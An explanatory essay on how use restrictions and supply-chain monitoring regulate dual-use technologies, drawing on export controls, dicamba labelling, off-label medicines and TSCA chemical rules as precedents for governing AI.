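# Use restrictions and supply-chain monitoring for dual-use technologies, and their application to AI

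## Dual-use technologies and the two instruments

A dual-use technology has both valuable and seriously harmful uses. A fumigant that keeps insects out of grain can kill people in a closed room, and a radioactive source that treats tumours could also go into a dirty bomb. Export law gives the term a narrower meaning. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs dual-use export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. The European Union's definition, on its legal database EUR-Lex, covers items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. The EAR apply to much more than dual-use items, including purely civilian goods and some military goods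 that the arms-export rules leave out.

Governments can seldom ban a dual-use technology, because too many people depend on it, but they can seldom leave it unregulated either. Much of the regulation short of a ban relies on two instruments. A use restriction is a legal or contractual rule that permits a product for some uses or users and forbids it for others. Supply-chain monitoring uses registration, record-keeping, reporting, tracing or inspection to show where a controlled item is and who holds it.

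Suppose the label on a drum of hazardous fumigant lists two permitted uses, treating grain in sealed silos and treating timber, and the law makes any other use an offence. Only a registered seller may sell it, and the seller must record each buyer's name, the quantity and the date. The list on the label is the use restriction, and the register of sellers and the sales records are the monitoring. If a buyer who claims to own a timber yard resells the drum to someone who wants to clear bedbugs out of a block of flats, that is diversion, the passage of a lawfully made item to a forbidden user, place or use. If only two factories in the world make the fumigant, they form a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with few firms, through which most of the product must pass. Monitoring is easier at a chokepoint because inspectors can watch two factories but not every block of flats.

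Use restrictions and supply-chain monitoring are each weak alone. Without sales records, the restrictions on a product's label mainly restrain people who would have obeyed them anyway, and an inspector who finds an empty drum in a stairwell can't trace it back to the seller. If there are sales records but no use restrictions, the inspector can trace the drum to the stairwell but has no grounds to object unless it was stolen. Even together, the two instruments leave a gap, because sales records show who has the drum but not what they do with it. Regulators can narrow the gap by visiting sites, asking buyers their purpose before the sale, or limiting sales to certain kinds of buyer, which uses the buyer's identity as a proxy for the use.

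### Rules and standards

The label could also be vague or exact. "Store this chemical safely" is a standard, so a court decides what it required after something has gone wrong. "Keep no more than 200 litres on one site" is a bright-line rule, and anyone who knows how much is stored there can tell with little judgement whether it has been broken.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right number in advance. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them. If a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S and s, with R > S and r < s, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of occasions exceeds (R − S) / (s − r). For example, using invented figures, if the 200-litre limit costs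 an agency $1 million more to work out than "store safely" and saves $100 of advice per purchase, it recovers the extra cost after 10,000 purchases. A rule is therefore a good choice for a chemical with thousands of buyers, but probably not for a hazard that arises once a decade.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is. He also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, since a rule can be a single number or a forty-page table.

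The number is only a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what lawmakers care about, so it can give the wrong result. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy and the proxy fails. Following the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, it calls a rule overinclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and underinclusive when it leaves out conduct that its purpose gives every reason to cover. Schauer's example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". Similarly, the 200-litre limit stops a careful warehouse from holding 300 litres and lets a careless one keep 150 beside a kitchen. A lawmaker may reasonably accept errors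 of that size.

Some drafting errors are larger. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a loophole. Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System sent missiles into orbital trajectories but brought them down before they had completed a circuit, so they did not count as being in orbit. A better-worded ban followed in 1979. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, in 2011, defined them too broadly. The definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

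Those were drafting mistakes, but a proxy that starts out sound can also become outdated. The most relevant case for AI is the American control on supercomputer exports, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* follows through the 1990s. The control was meant to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and its proxy was speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 a supercomputer meant any machine above 195 MTOPS. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling faster computers, so the limit held back American exporters but did little to stop other countries from getting such machines. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than four hundred times the original figure. By then raising it hardly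 helped, because in the late 1990s engineers had learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that were faster than most supercomputers. A buyer could therefore build a forbidden machine from permitted ones. The government still kept the MTOPS measure until 2006.

The article's remedies are fewer proxies, a statement of purpose in the text of the rule, regular review and fast updating. BIS has shown that fast updating is possible. In October 2022 it began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, altered two products to fall within the limits and went on selling there. A year later BIS issued a new rule that covered the altered chips, waived the usual 30-day wait and brought the rule into force in under a week. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies again redesigned a chip to avoid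 the limits, she would control it the next day.

Updating the limit is an effective way to fix a stale proxy, but it sacrifices some of the predictability that made the bright line attractive. A company that expects the limit to move the day after it complies is following something closer to a standard ("do not sell China chips that are good for AI") with a temporary number attached. Updating also does not solve the underlying problem. According to the article, any fixed limit on chips, or on the computing power used to train a model, is likely to become both overinclusive and underinclusive as chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient.

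Exact rules also help people who want to evade them. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that someone who knows exactly what a rule prohibits, and how officials detect violations, can cause harm while narrowly complying. They note that tax authorities tend to keep their methods of detecting fraud secret for this reason. One compromise is to publish the exact limit but disclose little about which sales records will prompt an inspection.

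### Preventing misuse and keeping the use

Anderljung and Hazell are mainly concerned with where to intervene in what they call the "Misuse Chain", which runs from capability to harm. Someone first needs the means to carry out a misuse, which may include both AI and non-AI capabilities. The misuse then causes harm, for instance by exposing people to a fake image. Afterward, others can respond, such as by punishing the culprit or changing the rules. A government or company can intervene at any of these points by limiting capabilities, reducing the harm, or responding to it.

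Anderljung and Hazell's example of toxins shows how the parts of a capability fit together. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system that normally penalises toxicity, and reversed that setting. Within hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents such as VX. To use the list, an attacker would still have to make the substance, which takes ingredients, equipment or a company willing to synthesise it. Anderljung and Hazell suggest putting such models behind an online service that filters and logs what they produce, but they think controls outside AI, such as the screening of chemical orders, likely matter more.

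Nearly every control on misuse also blocks some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to judge it by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more heavily a control falls on misuse than on use. It has two factors: the share of misuses the control correctly identifies over the share of legitimate uses it wrongly flags, and the size of its effect on the misuses over the size of its effect on the uses. (Their verbal definition has this ratio upside down, with lost use on top, but their formula and their preference for a *high* ratio both need misuse on top.) Multiplied out, the two ratios give

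harm prevented / legitimate value lost

and a result above 1 means that the control prevents more harm than it costs in lost use.

Suppose the fumigant brings $100 million a year in benefits and misuse does $10 million of harm, a Value Ratio of 0.1. A purchase check stops 60 percent of the misuses and, by mistake, 3 percent of the legitimate uses, a Targetedness Ratio of 20. The product of the two ratios is 2, which means the check prevents $6 million of harm and loses $3 million of value. If the check wrongly stops 10 percent of legitimate uses, the product falls to 0.6 and the check does more damage than good. When misuse is rare compared with legitimate use, the result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Real detectors can be far less precise than this hypothetical one. An OpenAI tool of the time for recognising machine-written text had a true positive rate of 26 percent and a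 false positive rate of 9 percent, a ratio of about 3.

The formula omits the cost of running the control and any loss of privacy, both of which Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge elsewhere. Its inputs are also hard to obtain, since an agency can count the sales it refused but has to guess how many poisonings would have followed. The formula is still useful for laying out a disagreement, because two people who differ over a control can at least find out which number they disagree about.

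Controls on capabilities come early in the chain, when little is known about what a person intends, so Anderljung and Hazell expect them to be blunter than later measures. They think these controls are warranted when later measures would not be enough, the potential harm is large and a well-targeted control is available. They give the example of nuclear weapons, where later measures fall short because defences against a weapon already in flight are so poor. Tracing is well targeted. If a provider can link a harmful output to the account that requested it, the police can find the culprit with almost no effect on other users. Sales records have the same advantage, which is probably the best argument for using monitoring alongside use restrictions.

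### The AI supply chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats the AI supply chain as a network of organisations, from hardware manufacturers and human annotators to the end-users of AI products. The hardware side starts with chip designers; *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces the silicon. Packaging joins the silicon to fast memory, and server makers build the result into boards and racks. A data-centre operator installs the servers and may rent out their computing power, or compute. A developer uses compute to train a model, a deployer builds the model into a product, and a user uses the product. One company can fill several of these roles. The tightest chokepoints are in the hardware. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints,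 one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI; three firms share the market for high-bandwidth memory; and Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, though that last figure seems to date from 2021. The research group Epoch AI found that four chip designers took over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of one key type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. AI chips would therefore be easier to count at the memory and packaging stages than at the foundry, where they are a small part of the output. Trained models are much harder to count. A model consists of numbers called weights, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a thief can copy them without removing the original.

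### Precedents and agencies

Researchers who look to older regimes for lessons about AI have mostly picked their cases by intuition. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried a systematic search. It scored US federal agencies on five measures: the number of binding words such as "shall" and "must" in their regulations, the share of staff with doctorates, fines against large companies, how often their regulations use terms for assessing risk, and how often they use terms for assessing uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came first, with nearly twice the score of the runner-up, the Federal Reserve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reached the top five percent, but BIS and the Drug Enforcement Administration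 (DEA) did not.

The researchers acknowledge that word counts are a crude measure. The FDA scored zero on uncertainty, although two of the five experts they interviewed named it as an agency that handles uncertainty well, and a regulation on train horns was among the highest-scoring in the country. They offer the ranking as a list of cases to study and endorse none of them. The ranking is an even weaker guide to use restrictions and monitoring, because none of the five measures captures whether an agency limits what people do with a product or tracks it through the supply chain. The EPA's three highest-scoring regulations all concern air pollution rather than pesticide labels, but one of the NRC's top three requires operators to account for fissile material, which is monitoring in the strict sense. BIS and the DEA are not in the top group, but that is a poor reason to pass over them, since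 both restrict and monitor far more directly than the bank supervisors that rank above them.

| Agency | What it restricts | What it monitors or makes others record | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Sale and uses of pesticides; some uses of industrial chemicals | Products, producers and production volumes | Makers, sellers and users |
| FDA | Sale of medicines; for some risky ones, who may prescribe, dispense or receive them | Prescription medicines on their way from maker to pharmacy | Makers, wholesalers, pharmacies and some prescribers |
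| BIS | Exports of listed items, and of other items for certain uses or users | Licences, exporters' records and some items after arrival | Exporters and re-exporters |
| DEA | Who may make, sell, prescribe or dispense controlled drugs; trade in their precursors | Stocks, orders and sales | Makers, distributors, pharmacies and prescribers |
| NRC | Who may hold radioactive material, and for what purpose | The more dangerous sources, from manufacture to disposal | Licence holders, such as hospitals and industrial firms |
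| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with the Department of Agriculture | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | Laboratories, their inventories and their transfers | Laboratories and their staff |

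## Permitted-use rules for pesticides, medicines and chemicals

American law limits the uses of pesticides, medicines and industrial chemicals, but it puts the duty on different people in each case. Pesticide law binds the person who applies the product. Medicines law mostly binds the company, by limiting what it may claim for a drug, while doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses. Chemicals law requires makers and processors to notify the EPA before starting certain new uses, and it lets the agency ban individual existing uses.

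### Pesticides: binding the user

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), nobody may sell a pesticide that the EPA has not registered. The agency registers a product if it judges that the product will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that weighs risks against benefits. As part of that judgement, the EPA and the maker agree on the label's wording, and anyone who then uses the product in a way inconsistent with the label breaks federal law. The EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* summarizes this as "The label is the law", with civil fines for violations and criminal prosecution for knowing ones. The EPA classifies riskier products as "restricted use", and only trained, certified applicators may apply them or supervise their application.

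The weedkiller dicamba is perhaps the hardest test this design has faced. Judge Fletcher (2020) recounts its early history in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Dicamba kills broadleaf plants of all kinds, including soybeans, fruit trees, vegetables and oaks. Droplets blow away during spraying, and hours or days later the chemical can turn to vapour and travel a mile or more, especially in hot weather. For decades farmers therefore used it mainly to clear fields before planting. Then weeds evolved resistance to glyphosate, the ingredient in Roundup, and the seed and chemical company Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that could survive dicamba. In 2016 the EPA approved new, less volatile versions for spraying "over the top" of these crops during the growing season, in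 34 states.

The approval depended on the label, which required users to stay within a wind limit, keep the spray boom low, and leave an untreated strip of 110 feet at the downwind edge of the field. They could not spray if rain was due or during a temperature inversion, when warm air traps cooler air and any vapour near the ground. The EPA expected these limits to "eliminate any offsite exposures". In 2017, the first season, state agriculture departments investigated 2,708 complaints of dicamba damage, and university scientists estimated that drift had injured 3.6 million acres of soybeans, about 4 percent of the national crop. The agency responded by tightening the label, and did so repeatedly over the next decade.

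| Growing seasons | Permitted wind (mph) | Downwind buffer | Permitted hours | Latest point in the season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Up to 15 | 110 feet | Any, except during inversions | No limit |
| 2018 | 3 to 10 | 110 feet | Sunrise to sunset | No limit |
| 2019–2020 | 3 to 10 | 110 feet | One hour after sunrise to two hours before sunset | 45 days after planting soybeans, 60 for cotton |
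| 2021–2023 | 3 to 10 | 240 feet, or 310 near protected species | As in 2019–2020 | 30 June for soybeans, 30 July for cotton |
| 2026–2027 | 3 to 10 | 240 feet | As in 2019–2020 | A set growth stage for soybeans |

The 2018 season was close to an experiment, because some states added their own rules to the federal label. Minnesota banned over-the-top spraying after 20 June and, before then, on any day when field temperatures passed 85°F. Complaints there fell from 250 in 2017 to 29 in 2018. Arkansas banned it from mid-April to the end of October, and complaints fell from 986 to 200. Illinois added no rules, and complaints rose from 245 to 330. Across the eight states with the most soybeans, which include Minnesota and Illinois, complaints fell from 1,287 to 1,064. Almost all of that drop was in Minnesota, and the total for the other seven states only went from 1,037 to 1,035, so the figures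 are little evidence that the tighter federal label reduced complaints.

This evidence is one year of complaints rather than measured damage, and weather and crop timing differ between states. It also doesn't show that Minnesota's rule succeeded because it was easy to follow. The date and heat limit kept dicamba out of the air in the weeks when it vaporises most, and a more complicated rule with the same effect might have worked just as well. Still, a date and a temperature are very clear limits, and a neighbour who sees a sprayer in a soybean field in July can tell that something is wrong without knowing the wind speed.

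The federal label had become hard to obey. By late 2018 it ran to forty pages. Bill Johnson and Joe Ikley of Purdue University calculated how many hours the previous, looser label would have allowed for spraying at a site in Indiana in June 2018. They found 47 hours, and only two days that allowed a full eight-hour workday of spraying. The true figure may have been lower, because they counted only actual rain, while the label also banned spraying when rain was forecast. A grain farmer in Kentucky described a field of tolerant soybeans with sensitive crops on every side. The label forbade spraying when the wind was below 3 miles per hour or blowing towards a sensitive crop. Both limits are reasonable, but together they left no legal time to spray that field.

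In a 2018 survey by the Illinois Fertilizer and Chemical Association, about 66 percent of respondents said their operators had been able to follow the dicamba label effectively, 28 percent said they could most of the time, and 6 percent said they could not. The respondents were commercial sprayers judging their own conduct, in a state where complaints had just risen by a third, so they may have overstated their compliance. If their answers are roughly right, though, dicamba may have been drifting even when people followed the instructions.

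In June 2020 the Ninth Circuit vacated the approvals, cancelling their legal effect. Fletcher wrote that the EPA had understated the damage and ignored strong evidence that many users would not comply. The agency had weighed the benefits of dicamba against the risks that would remain if everyone followed the label. The court held that it also had to count the harm from people who didn't. This requirement is demanding for any regulator that relies on use restrictions, but it is probably right, because a restriction reduces harm only to the extent that people follow it.

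The opinion also describes a harm that no label could account for. Farmers whose ordinary soybeans had been damaged said they would switch to dicamba-tolerant seed to protect themselves, so the damage was in effect helping to sell the product. The area planted with the trait rose from 27 million acres in 2017 to 56 million in 2018, though some of that growth surely came from farmers who wanted the weed control.

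### Dicamba after 2020

Four months after the ruling, in October 2020, the EPA approved over-the-top dicamba again, this time for five years. It required a volatility-reducing additive in every tank, widened the buffers and replaced the limits based on planting dates with fixed calendar dates. The choice of dates shows how a regulator can estimate a fixed cutoff's effects on use and harm in advance. According to figures reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the 30 June cutoff for soybeans could have prevented 55 percent of the reported incidents, while leaving time to treat about 45 percent of the crop twice and 84 percent once. For cotton the EPA chose 30 July, which let growers treat 90 percent of the crop twice but could have prevented less than 5 percent of incidents.

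EPA said it was 90 percent confident the new controls would keep dicamba on the field. After the 2021 season, EPA (2021) counted about 3,500 incident reports, with more than a million acres of soybeans allegedly damaged, and acknowledged "little change in number, severity, or geographic extent" compared with earlier years. The true total was probably much larger. EPA's *Dicamba 2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents* explains that the agency had compared its own reports with a 2018 Department of Agriculture survey of soybean growers and found about one report for every 25 incidents in the survey. If that ratio still held, 3,500 reports would represent nearly 90,000 incidents. A separate survey of midwestern specialty-crop growers found that only 6 percent reported herbicide damage when they detected it, although the respondents could not say which herbicide had caused it.

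State officials disagreed about why the stricter label did so little. Some told the EPA that dicamba was moving even though applicators followed the label. Others said that applicators struggled with the instructions or ignored them. According to the Arizona court's summary, the EPA's own review found that the calendar dates, together with a duty to keep records, had probably improved compliance. The EPA thought the buffer rules were complex enough to make violations likely, because the right distance depended on the county, the wind direction and the neighbouring plants. Within this one label, applicators seem to have followed the simple rule more closely than the complicated one.

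Violations are also hard to prove, because dicamba vapour can drift more than a mile and dozens of farms in a county may have sprayed in the same week. Certification and sales records can show who holds dicamba, and spray records can show who claims to have sprayed it and when, but neither can show whose vapour caused the damage. The Kentucky farmer said neighbours accused of causing damage would answer "You can't prove it", and that violators regarded the fines as a cost of doing business. A user who violates the label's rules saves a crop and faces a small chance of a fine, while somebody else bears the damage.

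In February 2024 the federal court in Arizona vacated the approvals a second time because the EPA had issued them without the notice and public comment that FIFRA requires for a new use. When deciding whether to leave the approvals in place while the agency corrected the error, the court also called the EPA's reasoning circular. The EPA had assumed that the controls would stop drift, concluded that drift posed almost no risk, and so saw no need to estimate neighbours' losses from drift. The ruling left growers without a registered over-the-top product for the 2024 and 2025 seasons, although the agency allowed some use of existing stocks.

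All three makers applied again. According to DTN's *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again* (2026), the EPA proposed in July 2025 to approve their products with new restrictions, and approved them on 6 February 2026, two years after the Arizona ruling. The approval covers the 2026 and 2027 seasons and expires in February 2028. It halves the yearly maximum to one pound of dicamba per acre, doubles the required dose of the volatility-reducing additive, and forbids spraying when the forecast temperature reaches 95°F. Between 85 and 95°F, growers may spray only half of their untreated acres and must wait two days before treating the rest. They must also earn points from a list of conservation practices, such as cover crops and buffer strips, and record every application.

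The EPA describes these as its strictest protections ever for dicamba, and on paper they are, but they are not especially clear-cut. To check the rule for warm days, an inspector needs the forecast, the farmer's total acreage of tolerant crops in the county and an honest record of what the farmer sprayed two days earlier, whereas checking Minnesota's 2018 rule required only a thermometer. The federal cutoff for spraying each season now depends on the crop's stage of growth. Penn State Extension's *Dicamba products re-registration for XtendFlex soybean quick facts* gives the start of flowering as the limit for two of the products and an earlier leaf stage for the third. Some states have gone back to using dates. In Iowa, according to Farm Progress' *5 dicamba changes you need to know for 2026*, spraying on soybeans must stop on 12 June or at that leaf stage, whichever comes first.

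The 2026 approval also binds the maker much more closely than the phrase "the label binds the user" would suggest. The registration notice for Bayer's product Stryax, which the American Soybean Association (2026) attached to a court petition, runs to fourteen pages. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, must track the distribution of Stryax and of the additive, and make sure that enough of the additive reaches dealers for farmers to use all the Stryax legally. It must train applicators every year and instruct retailers not to sell the product without explaining the additive rules. It must also pass on to the EPA every complaint of dicamba damage it receives, even where another company's product or a user's own misuse may be to blame. The use restriction has therefore acquired a supply-chain monitoring programme, with the maker running much of it. (The notice calls the registration "unconditional",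 a term of art meaning that the EPA needs no further data to support the approval. DTN and the National Agricultural Law Center, a research centre on farm law, both call it conditional.)

Both sides have sued. The National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026), filed jointly with three environmental groups, asks the Ninth Circuit to cancel the approval. Four days later, the American Soybean Association asked another appeals court to review the approval's conditions, which it calls arbitrary. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that the challenge to the first approval was still undecided when that approval expired. Courts did strike down the 2018 and 2020 approvals, but only after they had been in force for nineteen months and more than three years, respectively. An expiry date is valuable because it forces the agency to look at the evidence again, but it can also mean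 that an approval ends before a court rules on it.

The Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups suing, has raised a different objection in *Documents* (2026), which describes government records showing that the EPA offered Bayer a range of possible restrictions, from more to less protective, before it published its proposal. The options Bayer chose in May 2025 resembled those the agency proposed that July. This account comes from a litigant, and a regulator does have to ask a maker what is workable. Still, the design is weak because the company with most to gain from a lenient label helps to write it, while the neighbours have no say until the public comment stage.

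A federally approved label can also protect the pesticide's maker from lawsuits. In June 2026 the Supreme Court curbed thousands of lawsuits accusing Bayer of failing to warn users that Roundup causes cancer, according to *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups* (Hickman, 2026). Law360's *The Moments That Shaped The Monsanto Decision* reports that the Court ruled 7–2 that the federal pesticide statute pre-empts, or displaces, the state-law claims. Those cases concern warnings about glyphosate rather than dicamba drift, but they show that a government that sets the wording of a label takes on responsibility for its accuracy, because errors in the approved text become harder for anyone else to correct.

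### Medicines: binding the seller's claims

A new medicine also needs federal approval for stated uses and comes with an approved label, but the legal effect is quite different. The FDA reviews evidence that a drug is safe and effective for the uses its maker proposes, and the maker may then sell and promote it for those uses. If the company promotes the drug for something else, prosecutors can treat it as "misbranded", on the theory that its label lacks adequate directions for a use the company intends. But a doctor may prescribe the drug for any condition, because Congress left the practice of medicine to the states, the profession and the courts that hear malpractice claims.

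Doctors often use this freedom to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (*Archives of Internal Medicine*, 2006) studied prescriptions for 160 common drugs, using 2001 data from a national survey of office-based doctors. They compared the diagnosis behind each prescription with the drug's approved uses. About 21 percent of the prescriptions were off-label, and 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support. The off-label rate varied widely between drugs and was 83 percent for gabapentin, which was then approved mainly for epilepsy.

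Later figures are similar, though they measure different things. Eguale and colleagues found in 2012 that about 11 percent of prescriptions from a network of primary-care doctors in Quebec were off-label. Hoon and colleagues reported in *Pediatrics* in 2019 that American doctors ordered at least one off-label drug at about 18.5 percent of children's office visits between 2006 and 2015. Off-label rates are high for children partly because companies have often not tested drugs in children, so the labels lack instructions for treating them.

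An old drug can be the best treatment for a condition nobody has paid to get onto its label, so a high off-label rate is a problem only if the evidence for those uses is weak. A 2016 study by Eguale and colleagues compared how often doctors stopped a drug because of an adverse event among about 46,000 of the Quebec patients. After adjustment, the rate was 44 percent higher for off-label uses than for approved ones. Almost all of the excess came from uses without strong evidence, and off-label uses with strong evidence had a rate close to that of approved uses. The study was observational, so sicker patients may account for some of the gap, but the pattern is about what one would expect if the FDA's review were filtering out riskier uses.

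Because doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, enforcement focuses on what companies say about them. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, which made gabapentin under the brand name Neurontin, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million over promotion for unapproved uses. In 2009 Pfizer reached a $2.3 billion settlement over the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. A much smaller case then put this approach in doubt. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a drug approved for symptoms of the sleep disorder narcolepsy. In 2005 a doctor working with investigators recorded him promoting it for other conditions, including fibromyalgia. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug.

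In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York voted two to one to throw out a conviction for promoting a drug for off-label (unapproved) uses. The majority reasoned that because off-label prescribing is legal, a ban on truthful promotion keeps information from doctors without preventing the use. To avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, it read the statute as not making truthful off-label promotion alone a crime. The dissenting judge replied that the approval system depends on companies having a reason to seek approval for each use, and that a company free to promote every use would have little reason to seek approval for more than one. The majority is right that forbidding someone to recommend a lawful act is odd. But the law permits off-label prescribing on the assumption that doctors can judge evidence, and restricting promotion was the main way to make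 companies produce that evidence.

The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and companies still face penalties for false or misleading promotion. But it shows a weakness in any system that controls a product through the seller's claims, including the AI rules discussed in a later section. When the government restricts speech instead of use, it has to defend that restriction under constitutional law.

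For a few drugs, the FDA does not rely on the doctor's judgement alone. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, for a complication of leprosy. The maker could sell it only through a closed programme that registered prescribers, pharmacies and patients, limited supplies, and required contraception and regular pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant. The programme did not confine the drug to leprosy, and most of the patients who took it in the early years had cancer. The FDA designed the restrictions to prevent use during pregnancy, which was what made the drug dangerous, and left doctors to decide which diseases to treat with it. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require such programmes.

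The acne drug isotretinoin, which also causes birth defects, provides better evidence on whether closed programmes work. After two looser schemes, the FDA in 2006 required a programme called iPLEDGE, whose formal rules are among the strictest use restrictions in American medicine. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all enrol. A patient who could become pregnant must pledge to use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex, and must take a pregnancy test every month. The pharmacist must get authorisation from a central system before dispensing each month's supply.

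iPLEDGE has had a small measured effect. In the *Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology* in 2011, Shin and colleagues compared pregnancies in one large health system before and after iPLEDGE replaced an earlier scheme. They found 3.11 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the earlier scheme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nationally, reported pregnancies fell from 768 in 2006 to between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 to 2017, according to a 2019 study by Tkachenko and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*. This fall is hard to interpret because the counts don't account for the number of patients, and iPLEDGE itself may have increased reporting in its first year.

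Neither result shows that the restrictions have no effect. The earlier scheme already asked for pregnancy tests, so Shin and colleagues measured only what compulsory enrolment and central checks added. The most likely explanation for the results is that the programme can confirm that a laboratory reported a negative pregnancy test, but not that a patient used contraception. The programme also delays every patient who complies. When its operator moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and pharmacists could not access it, and some patients missed treatment.

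### Chemicals: notice of new uses and bans on old ones

Most industrial chemicals have never had a list of approved uses. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, tens of thousands of them were already on the market, and the law let them stay. TSCA therefore permits uses by default and gives the EPA two ways to restrict them.

A significant new use rule lets the EPA review a new use of a chemical before it begins. The EPA first identifies a use that is not already ongoing. It then considers how much of the chemical the use would involve, how it would change the kind, size and duration of people's exposure, and how companies would make, handle and dispose of the chemical. If it decides that the use is significant and new, it issues a rule naming that use. A company that wants to make, import or process the chemical for that use must then notify the EPA at least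 90 days in advance. The agency reviews the risk and can allow, restrict or forbid the use. Since a 2016 amendment, the company cannot start until the agency has made its determination. People who only use the chemical, such as householders, do not have to notify the EPA.

A significant new use rule costs companies little because none has yet invested in the use. In April 2019 the EPA applied one to asbestos products that had left the American market, such as some floor tiles and roof coatings, so that no company could bring them back without notifying the agency. The rule does not cover uses already under way. To restrict those, the EPA needs section 6 of TSCA, which lets it ban or limit individual uses of a chemical where it finds an unreasonable risk.

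The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how hard it once was to ban a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). After a decade of work, the agency issued a rule in 1989 to phase out nearly all asbestos products. A federal appeals court overturned most of it in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. TSCA then required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The court read this as requiring the agency to work through less drastic options for each product before it could justify a ban. The court also objected to the cost, which the EPA itself estimated at $43 million to $76 million per life saved for banning asbestos pipe and $72 million to $106 million for banning asbestos shingles. The surviving parts of the rule covered a few products and any future new uses, which had no existing industry to defend them.

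After that defeat, the EPA almost entirely gave up using section 6 to regulate chemicals already in use. Having failed to ban asbestos, one of the best-documented causes of cancer in industry, it had little hope of banning anything else. In 2016 Congress rewrote the law, removing the "least burdensome" test and setting deadlines. The agency must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and weigh costs only when choosing how to respond.

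In March 2024 the EPA used the new powers to ban the continuing uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported. Even this ban sets different deadlines for different uses. Most brake and gasket products had six months, while some plants that use asbestos filters to make chlorine have up to twelve years to convert. Industry groups challenged the rule in court. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the ban, but a few weeks later it decided to keep it. The 2024 rule came about 45 years after the agency began work on the first one.

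The EPA restricted methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, more quickly, but its first ban shows the weakness of regulating one use at a time. The solvent's vapour can kill a person working in a closed bathroom within hours. In 2019 the agency banned its sale to consumers for removing paint but left commercial use alone. Hoang and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, identified 85 American deaths from the solvent between 1980 and 2018, 74 of them among people at work, whom the ban did not cover. In 2024 the agency extended the ban to all consumer uses and most industrial and commercial ones. For the remaining uses, such as making other chemicals, employers must keep exposure below 2 parts per million over a working day, compared with the 25 that workplace law allows, and suppliers must notify those further down the supply chain of the restrictions. In 2025 the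 agency moved to give non-federal laboratories more time to comply.

### A product with countless uses

Pesticide law generally forbids any use that the label does not permit. This works because the permitted uses are few enough to write down, though even a narrow use can require a long label. By 2018, the label for using dicamba on two tolerant crops filled forty pages. A general-purpose product has too many uses to list individually, so a regulator would have to either write a list so broad that it restrained nobody or forbid many harmless uses by omission. The regulator would also need certified users and a way to trace harm to the person who caused it. Tracing harm has proved difficult even with licensed farmers and mandatory spray records.

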